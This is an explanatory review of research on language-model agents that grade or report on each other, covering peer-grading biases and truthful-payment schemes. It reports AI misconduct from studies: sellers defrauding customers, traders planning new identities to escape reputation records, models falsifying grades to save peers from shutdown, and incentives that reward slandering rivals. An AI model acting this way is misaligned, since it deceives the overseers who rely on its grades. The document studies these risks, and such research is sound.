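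The scheme sorts reporting into three categories: admitted abuse for competitive advantage, reports that mention competition without admitting abuse, and everything else. These categories are based on the motives agents state, so they don't show which reports are false. A truthful report could fall into the first category if the agent made it to take the rule-breaker's place, while an invented offence would fall into the third if the agent never mentioned its rival's rank. To count false reports, researchers would also have to compare each accusation with what the target did, which a simulation can record automatically.

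*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a similar rivalry in peer review, where places are scarce and reviewers can collude with partners and sabotage competitors. Language-model agents also sabotaged members of their own group, which a model based on payoffs alone did not predict. Language models may therefore harm others for reasons other than personal gain, much as some envelope stuffers underrated rivals when they gained nothing by it. If so, the table of profitable lies would not fully predict what such agents report.

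Competing agents can also attack each other's reputations when they vote on who performed best. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), agents that judged their opponents in a debate showed signs of strategic voting and scapegoating, which the researchers define as deliberately criticising an opponent to save oneself. Yet peer judging tended to reduce hostile competition overall, and the votes broadly agreed with an outside ranking of the models. The scapegoating was identified from the wording of the votes by another language model, which could have mistaken deserved criticism for an attack.

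*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulations in which language-model agents acted as expert sellers who knew what their customers needed when the customers did not. Sellers with default or self-interested instructions tried to defraud customers when they could. Instructions to value equality or everyone's total benefit removed nearly all of this dishonesty, while reputation had mixed effects on it.

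A penalty for lying also fails if the liar can escape its own record. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), researchers probed agents' reasoning for plans to exploit a reputation system, which the agents had not been told to do. They found an intention to return under a new identity in 63% of cases. This finding concerns traders escaping their own bad records, but a reporter caught slandering a rival could do the same. To punish false reports, a market would have to make new identities hard to obtain or give newcomers' reports little weight.

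### Testing a relative reward directly

Researchers could test the effect of competition directly in ALIGN's donation game. In half of the runs, each agent would receive a fixed bonus. In the other half, the bonus would have the same expected amount but depend on the agent's lead over the average of the others. Researchers would compare how often witnesses falsely accused donors who had helped them, checking each accusation against the program's record of donations. The runs with a fixed bonus would provide the missing baseline, which is how often agents make false accusations through error or unprovoked lying.

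Researchers would need to word the instructions as carefully as they set the size of the bonus. A language model has no money to spend, so offering it a reward means telling it what to value. An agent told to finish ahead of the others by any means may slander them because it takes this as permission. An agent told only how its payoff is calculated would have to discover that slander raises it. The sellers who became honest under different instructions show how much the wording can matter. Researchers could vary the instructions and the bonus separately by combining each payment rule with both a neutral instruction and one that emphasises winning.

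Five runs per model would also be too few to detect any but a large effect. Each run produces 36 reports, so five produce 180. If the share of false reports rose from 5% to 15%, the count would rise from 9 to 27, which would look convincing if the reports were independent. But the agents in a run all read the same public log, and one accusation can set off others. All 18 extra false reports could come from a single run in which trust collapsed early.

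## Language models that grade each other's work

Developers increasingly ask language models to grade other models' answers, because this is faster and cheaper than asking people. The grader is then the reporter, the model that wrote the answer is the target, and the audience is whoever uses the grade, such as a developer choosing between two models.

A language model may grade another model's work wrongly for three reasons. It may be biased or unable to judge the work, even though it gains nothing from a wrong grade. Its instructions may give it a stake in the result, for example by telling it to finish ahead of the models it grades. Earlier training may also have rewarded it for ranking above others, so that it marks rivals down even when its instructions don't mention competition. Wrong grades from models with no stake are mostly errors, and they provide the baseline for measuring any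 effect of competition.

### Grades from models with nothing to gain

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and grade every answer from 1 to 10. A model's peer score was its average grade from the other 11, and the peer scores used 55,440 grades in total. In the main version, graders saw the answers in random order without the models' names. The researchers then repeated the grading with the names visible, and again with the names hidden but the answers in a fixed order.

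| Possible bias | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model's grades for its own answers and its peers' grades for them | Most models graded themselves higher, but several did not |
| Identity | Visible and hidden names | Some models gained from visible names and others lost |
| Position | Fixed and random order | The first answer scored 0.39 points higher, and no later one fell by more than 0.16 |
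| Severity | The average grade each model gave to others | Higher-ranked models tended to give lower grades (r = −0.685) |

The same model always came first in the fixed order, so the 0.39-point difference may have to do with that model's answers rather than its position.

The models at the top were the harshest graders. Rivalry could produce this pattern, but so could the way the scores are calculated, at least partly. The best model doesn't grade its own answers, so the answers it grades are slightly worse on average than those the others grade. A harsh grader also lowers every peer score except its own, which can raise its rank. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for severity in two ways, no model moved by more than two places.

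Despite these biases, the grades were very informative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the share of correct answers, compared with 0.538 for the models' grades of themselves. On a set of maths problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873. Agreement was weaker for individual answers to the models' own questions, where the correlation with one human grader's marks was 0.520.

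A dishonest grader could distort scores more than any of the measured biases. If one model gave a rival 1 instead of 8 on every question, the rival's peer score would fall by 7/11, or 0.64 points. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out self-grades doesn't prevent this. They didn't tell their models to compete, so their study doesn't show whether a model would lie this way.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference with rankings in *LLMs Judge Themselves*. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all older than those in the first study, ranked anonymous answers that included their own. The table shows the average rank each model gave its own answers and the average rank its peers gave them, where 1 is best.

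| Model | General questions: own ranking | General questions: peers' ranking | Maths: own ranking | Maths: peers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 2.52 | 2.93 | 2.08 | 2.74 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.15 | 4.34 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.63 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.31 | 2.43 | 3.22 | 2.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.02 | 3.93 | 2.88 | 3.73 |
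| Claude 3 Opus | 3.21 | 4.07 | 4.02 | 5.07 |

Gao and colleagues write that models consistently ranked themselves more favourably than their peers did, but their figures show two exceptions. In maths, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one version of GPT-4o ranked themselves less favourably than their peers did. Claude 3 Opus overrated itself the most in maths, where its peers ranked it last.

The researchers combined the six rankings by the Kemeny–Young method, which chooses the order that contradicts the individual rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Leaving out self-rankings changed a model's average place by at most about a third of a place. A model that cheats alone may also gain little. If four of the other five graders prefer a rival, a model that ranks itself higher still loses the comparison by four votes to two. The method offers much less protection when several graders have the same reason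 to put the same rival last, and Gao and colleagues leave such strategic behaviour to later research.

Graders can also influence one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer questions, then answer them again after reading the views of six invented people. A separate classifier estimated how likely each final answer was to endorse a particular falsehood. On TruthfulQA, the average estimate was 14.2% when the models read no views, 9.0% when all six people were right, and 32.6% when all six repeated the falsehood.

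These percentages describe the models' own answers, so they are not evidence of false grades. The researchers tested grading separately by having judges rate the same answer with and without the six views. Mistral's model rated answers higher after seeing correct views and lower after seeing wrong ones. Four other judges did the reverse, and the views barely changed a sixth judge's ratings on TruthfulQA. An organiser therefore can't correct for this influence by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and would do better to hide other models' opinions from the grader.

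Many grades were wrong simply because the judges didn't know the answer. On a five-point scale, the four small models gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

### Rewards written into the instructions

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned whether models competed for a reward while grading each other's work. It is therefore still unknown how much, if at all, such competition makes models falsely criticize their rivals' work.

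In the closest experiment, models reported their own confidence rather than grading each other's work. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixed an answer, the evidence for it and the model's initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence under different reward rules. Models exaggerated their confidence when the rule selected the answers with the highest reported confidence. A scoring rule that rewards honest confidence most reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

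In a further test, models could use a tool to calculate their payoffs. Two schemes designed to compensate models for reporting honestly then cut the share of reports that crossed the selection cutoff from 75.3% to 2.1% and 0.8%. The models evidently responded to the payoff rule, at least when they could work out its consequences.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives similar evidence about preferences. Model agents stated which partners they wanted, and a rule then matched them. The agents were mostly truthful under two rules that give no advantage to lying. Under a third rule, where lying can help, some agents got better partners by misreporting their preferences, at the expense of others. Lying can also help under the fourth rule, but there it often left the liar worse off. A model with a reason to slander a rival might therefore do so clumsily.

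These results, like the agents' lies about their own donations, don't show whether models would disparage someone else. Researchers could test this with the comparison of fixed and relative rewards suggested for the donation game, by having the same model grade the same set of a rival's right and wrong answers under both rewards.

### Passing grades for models that failed

There is better evidence of models overstating another model's performance. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, told eight models about their past dealings with another model and gave them tasks that could lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked them to protect it, but all eight did in some way. One way was to introduce errors into their work on purpose.

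Two of the tasks involved grading. In one, according to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, the grader had to give a grade from A to C based on a year's financial data. The data showed steady losses, so the guidelines required a C, which would shut the other model down. In the other, the grader marked 20 of the other model's outputs, and the researchers had made sure that an honest score would fall below the pass mark.

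Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking another model's wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would raise that model's score above the threshold. These grades were misreports rather than errors, because Gemini treated the answers as wrong in its stated reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused tasks that would shut the other model down and openly explained why, so its user at least knew that there was no grade.

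The replication covered five of the eight models. It confirmed that graders were more lenient towards models that had cooperated with them, but did not confirm the size of the effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The exact rates are not very reliable because each condition had only 50 runs and developers update the models without notice.

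The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a general reluctance to cause serious harm fits better.

These graders acted as if they gained when the target gained, which is the opposite of rivalry. A test of competitive rewards would need to allow for this. If graders start out too lenient, a reward for outranking others could make their average grade more accurate by cancelling the leniency, and a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the false reports. Counting the correct answers that graders marked as wrong would be safer.

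### How training could reward false grades

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model produces and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grades a model gives others affect its own score, training can change how it grades.

Suppose four models grade each other from 0 to 10, and all of them deserve an 8. Each model's result is the average of its three peers' grades. Under a relative reward, a model receives its own result minus the average result of the other three. Under a shared reward, every model receives the average of all four results. The table shows what one model receives if the other three grade honestly.

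| What the model does | Relative reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grades honestly | 0 | 8 |
| Takes 3 points off one rival | 0.33 | 7.75 |
| Takes 3 points off all three | 1 | 7.25 |
| Adds 2 points to one peer | −0.22 | 8.17 |
| Adds 2 points to all three | −0.67 | 8.5 |

The relative reward leads models to give low grades, even if they don't plan to. A model's grades vary a little from one attempt to the next, and the harsher attempts earn more, so training makes harsh grading more common. Once all four models take 3 points off everyone, each earns 0 again, but a model that went back to honest grades would earn −1. Training keeps lowering the grades until they are all 0.

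The shared reward favours high grades in the same way. Models don't have to agree to cover for each other's mistakes, because raising any model's grade raises every model's reward. The incentive to raise grades ends when every grade is 10, and these grades are as uninformative as the zeros.

A shared reward need not lead models to cover up each other's faults if it depends on something the group can't grade for itself. Suppose one model writes code, another checks it, and both earn 1 point when the checker approves the code and nothing when it reports a fault. If the checker approves faulty code, an outside inspector may find the fault, and then both lose 4 points instead of earning 1. With a 10% chance of this, covering up earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, which is more than the checker gets for reporting the fault. Above 20%, the average is negative, so the checker does better by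 reporting it.

This arithmetic about rewards doesn't show how far training would push a real model. Developers also train models to be honest, which could counteract the pressure to give false grades, as a dislike of lying seems to do in people. The table also assumes that the grades a model gives others affect its own reward. Many training methods compare a model's attempts with one another, but this creates no reason for false grades if a separate grader scores the attempts.

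A falsely low grade from such a model may be a misreport or a mistake. Training could make the model grade rivals down while leaving it able to recognise good work, or it could damage that ability. A developer could try to tell which has happened by asking the model to assess the same answer when no rival is involved. An accurate assessment would suggest that the model can still recognise good work and that the low grade was a misreport.

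### Paying judges by comparing their reports

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, criticise an earlier training-free method, the consensus game, for a similar weakness. The consensus game uses one model to answer questions and another to judge the answers, and rewards them when they agree. The judge can therefore get more reward by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting it.

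Their own method is a form of peer prediction, like the payment scheme in Amravati. One model writes the answers, and several judges each label every answer "right" or "wrong". The method then compares each judge's labels with those of every other judge.

To do so, the scheme divides the questions into two sets and makes a two-by-two table of counts for each. The determinant of such a table is

(both say "wrong" × both say "right") − (only the first says "right" × only the second says "right")

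The judge's payment from this comparison is the determinant for the first set multiplied by the determinant for the second.

Suppose there are two sets of four questions, and in each set the second judge correctly labels two answers "wrong" and two "right". The rows of each matrix are the first judge's labels and the columns are the second judge's, with "wrong" before "right".

| First judge's labels in each set | Matrix for each set | Determinant | Payment |
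|---|---|---|---|
| All true | [2, 0; 0, 2] | 4 | 16 |
| One wrong answer called right | [1, 0; 1, 2] | 2 | 4 |
| Everything called right | [0, 0; 2, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| Every label reversed | [0, 2; 2, 0] | −4 | 16 |

A judge who approves everything agrees with the honest judge half the time but gets no reward, because the scheme rewards only labels that vary with the other judge's labels. This is the scheme's main advantage over a simple reward for agreement.

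More generally, suppose a judge calls a share *s* of the answers it believes wrong "right", and a share *t* of the answers it believes right "wrong". Its expected payment is then the honest payment multiplied by

(1 − *s* − *t*)²

If a judge approves a fifth of the answers it believes wrong and is otherwise honest, it keeps 0.8², or 64%, of its payment. No choice of *s* and *t* gives more than 100%, whatever the other judges do, which is why Chen and colleagues call truthfulness a dominant strategy. But other strategies can tie with it. Reversing every label also earns 100%, and if all the other judges label at random, every strategy earns nothing on average.

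The result depends on several assumptions:

- The questions in a batch are similar, in the sense that judges' opinions of them follow the same statistical pattern.
- A judge uses the same strategy for every question.
- Judges' opinions are independent of each other once the truth about an answer is fixed.
- A judge values only the payment.

A judge that gives false reports about one rival's answers and honest reports about all the others violates the second assumption. The third is doubtful for language models because many of them learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. It also fails if judges can see each other's opinions. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, seeing those opinions changed both answers and ratings.

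Judges could even get a larger reward by all judging answers on something other than correctness, such as length. Suppose half of the answers are right, and each honest judge independently labels both right and wrong answers correctly 80% of the time. Two honest judges then agree on 68% of answers, and the determinant of their joint probabilities is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both instead called long answers right and short ones wrong, and half of the answers were long, they would always agree and the determinant would be 0.25. Since the reward grows with the square of the determinant, they would get nearly eight times as much by judging on length.

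In tests with three small judges, the method improved accuracy. The judges' majority vote was correct on 70.7% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On a set of difficult science questions, it was correct on 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA, an even harder test, it was correct on 22.5%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The gains show that the method can reduce errors. But the judges had no reason to lie in these tests, so the gains are little evidence of how the method would perform with judges that do.

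### When the judge also cares about rank

The fourth assumption excludes competition, so the proof by Chen and colleagues doesn't cover judges who have what *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) calls a direct interest in the outcome.

Suppose a judge can expect 10 points for honest labels but also competes with the model that wrote the answers. Calling all of that model's correct answers wrong would be worth 15 points to the judge, and calling only some of them wrong would be worth proportionally less.

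| Share of correct answers called wrong | Payment lost | Gain in rank | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 5 |

A judge in the table loses points by telling a small lie but gains points by telling a large one. If judges respond to the payment as intended, the payment would push a dishonest judge towards extreme slander. Doubling the payment would make every lie in the table unprofitable, but the organiser would have to know how much the judge valued its rank.

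A larger reward doesn't deter a judge from reversing every label, because the reversal loses it none of that reward. Suppose the rival answers 80% of the questions correctly. After the reversal, it appears to answer only 20% correctly. If lowering the rival's apparent accuracy from 80% to zero is worth 15 points to the judge, lowering it by 60 percentage points is worth 11.25. Whenever the rival is right more than half the time, a judge with even the slightest interest in rank gains more from reversing the labels than from reporting truthfully.

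Chen and colleagues limit training to small changes around a truthful starting point, which would keep a judge from drifting into such a reversal. The limit is then what protects the grades, since the payment is the same with or without it. A judge that already has a reason to harm its rival may not be truthful when training begins.

An impartial mechanism could keep a judge from gaining by lying about another model's work. Margalit and colleagues suggest using one if developers start training models to climb leaderboards that rely on peer grades.

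An organiser can also mix in answers known to be correct or incorrect, without telling the judge which they are. A judge that reverses every label would fail nearly all of these checks. Milder slander is harder to prove, because honest judges fail some of the checks too. In the tests by Guerra and colleagues, judges without an answer key gave known-correct answers a 4 or a 5 only 73.3% of the time. A judge that marks down a quarter of a rival's correct answers may therefore make no more mistakes than an honest one. The organiser would need to check whether it makes the same mistakes about models it doesn't compete with.
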